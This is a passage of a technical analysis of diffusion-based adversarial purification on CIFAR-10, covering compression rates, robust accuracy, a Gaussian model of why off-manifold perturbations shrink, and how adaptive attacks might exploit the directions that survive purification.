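| DDPM without the initial noise, compression rate | 0.461 | 0.248 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| DDPM without the initial noise, robust accuracy | 0.6% | 18.5% | 34.9% | 43.0% |
| DDIM, compression rate | 0.641 | 0.364 | 0.281 | 0.241 |
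| DDIM, robust accuracy | 0.1% | 2.2% | 10.9% | 15.6% |

Liu and Wei attribute the pattern to the classifier behind the purifier. If the purifier shrinks every perturbation to 0.231 of its length, an attack limited to 8/255 reaches the classifier at about 1.8/255. The robust accuracy should then equal the bare classifier's accuracy on purified clean images attacked at that smaller limit. For 100 steps, the predicted accuracies for the three purifiers are 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured accuracies are 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

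The prediction fits well, considering that it involves no attack on the purifier. The fit also means that purification removes a large part of most perturbations. Purification fails against an informed attacker because ordinary classifiers are so fragile that a quarter of the usual perturbation is often enough to cause a misclassification.

### Which directions survive

To explain the compression, Liu and Wei start with data that follow a bell curve with a different variance in each direction. The score, the direction that makes a point more probable, is then −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. A simple purifier takes small steps of size h along the score:

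x ← x − hΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

Take two points that differ only in a direction with variance σ². The mean cancels, and after one step their difference is multiplied by

1 − h/σ²

Suppose 40 of 3072 directions have a variance of 1 and stand for the manifold, while the rest have a variance of 0.01. With h = 0.001, each step multiplies a tangent difference by 0.999 and a normal one by 0.9. After 100 steps, 90% of the tangent component remains but less than 0.003% of the normal one. (Liu and Wei list 0.01 as the standard deviation in their simulation, but that would give a factor of −9 and make the steps explode, so they probably mean the variance.)

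A random perturbation starts with only 40/3072, or 1.3%, of its squared length along this manifold. Its tangent component becomes larger than its normal component after about 21 steps. By the end, nearly all of the remaining perturbation lies along the manifold, and its total length has fallen to about a tenth of the original.

For a real diffusion model, the initial noise hardly compresses anything, and by Liu and Wei's estimate it shrinks differences by no more than about 10%. The reverse process does the rest. Each of its steps multiplies a difference by roughly

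κ(1 − γλ)

where κ is close to 1, γ is a small number set by the noise schedule, and λ is how quickly the model's noise estimate changes in that direction. This λ comes from the Jacobian of the noise estimate, the table of how each output value responds to each input value. Liu and Wei call a direction on-manifold if λ is small and off-manifold if it is large. They followed random perturbations through the reverse process and found that compression was strong at first and then weakened, as in the bell-curve example. They conclude that diffusion models remove off-manifold perturbations and preserve on-manifold ones.

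The conclusion follows almost directly from these definitions, which count a direction as on-manifold if the purifier barely compresses it. The compression rates don't show whether such directions are tangent to the manifold of natural images. At 100 steps, the DDPM purifier leaves 5.3% (0.231²) of a random perturbation's squared length, as much as if it preserved 164 of the 3072 directions and removed the rest. The usual estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension are much lower, from 13 to 34.

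A purifier could produce this much compression without knowing anything about a curved manifold. If the data follow a bell curve, adding noise of variance s² and then removing it as well as possible multiplies a difference by about

σ² / (σ² + s²)

Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions hold 90% of the total variance in CIFAR-10. Pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the average variance is about 1.8 in those 98 directions and 0.0065 in the other 2,974. At t* = 0.1, s is about 0.17, so the purifier would keep 98% of a difference in a typical high-variance direction and 18% in a typical low-variance one. Averaged over all directions, the compression rate would be about 0.25, close to the measured 0.231. These averages hide large differences between directions, so the close match may be partly luck.

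The same estimate suggests that purifiers should struggle to remove smooth perturbations. The high-variance directions of photographs are mostly low-frequency, meaning gradual changes in brightness and colour, so purification should leave a smooth perturbation almost unchanged but remove most of a speckled one. But an image whose perturbation survives purification isn't necessarily on the manifold, because a smooth perturbation can still be unnatural, as in Shaar and colleagues' attack.

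An adaptive attacker would probably use the directions that survive purification. Shamir and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, 3.2% of an ordinary perturbation's squared length lay in the estimated tangent space. Suppose a purifier leaves that component unchanged and multiplies the normal one by 0.231. The gradient of the combined system then has squared components of 0.032 along the manifold and 0.968 × 0.231² ≈ 0.052 normal to it, so the tangent share rises from 3.2% to 38%. Adversarial examples made against a purified classifier could therefore have a very different geometry from those made against the classifier alone.

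The measured robust accuracy only partly supports this estimate. If attackers gained that much from the tangent directions, the purifier would in effect shrink perturbations only to 0.29 of their length, and robust accuracy should be around 10% instead of the measured 23.7%. Either the purifier also shrinks tangent components, or the attacks missed some perturbations, or Shamir and colleagues' tangent space differs too much from the directions that survive purification. Splitting adaptive perturbations into tangent and normal parts would help decide between these explanations.

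A simpler measurement would test ordinary adversarial examples directly. The compression rates come from random perturbations, and the distances for adversarial ones consist almost entirely of redrawn detail. One could instead purify a clean image, the same image with an ordinary adversarial perturbation, and the same image with random noise of equal length, using the same purification noise each time. If the adversarial perturbation kept clearly more than 5.3% of its squared length, it would be better aligned than random noise with the directions that the diffusion model preserves. Clearly less would mean it is worse aligned.
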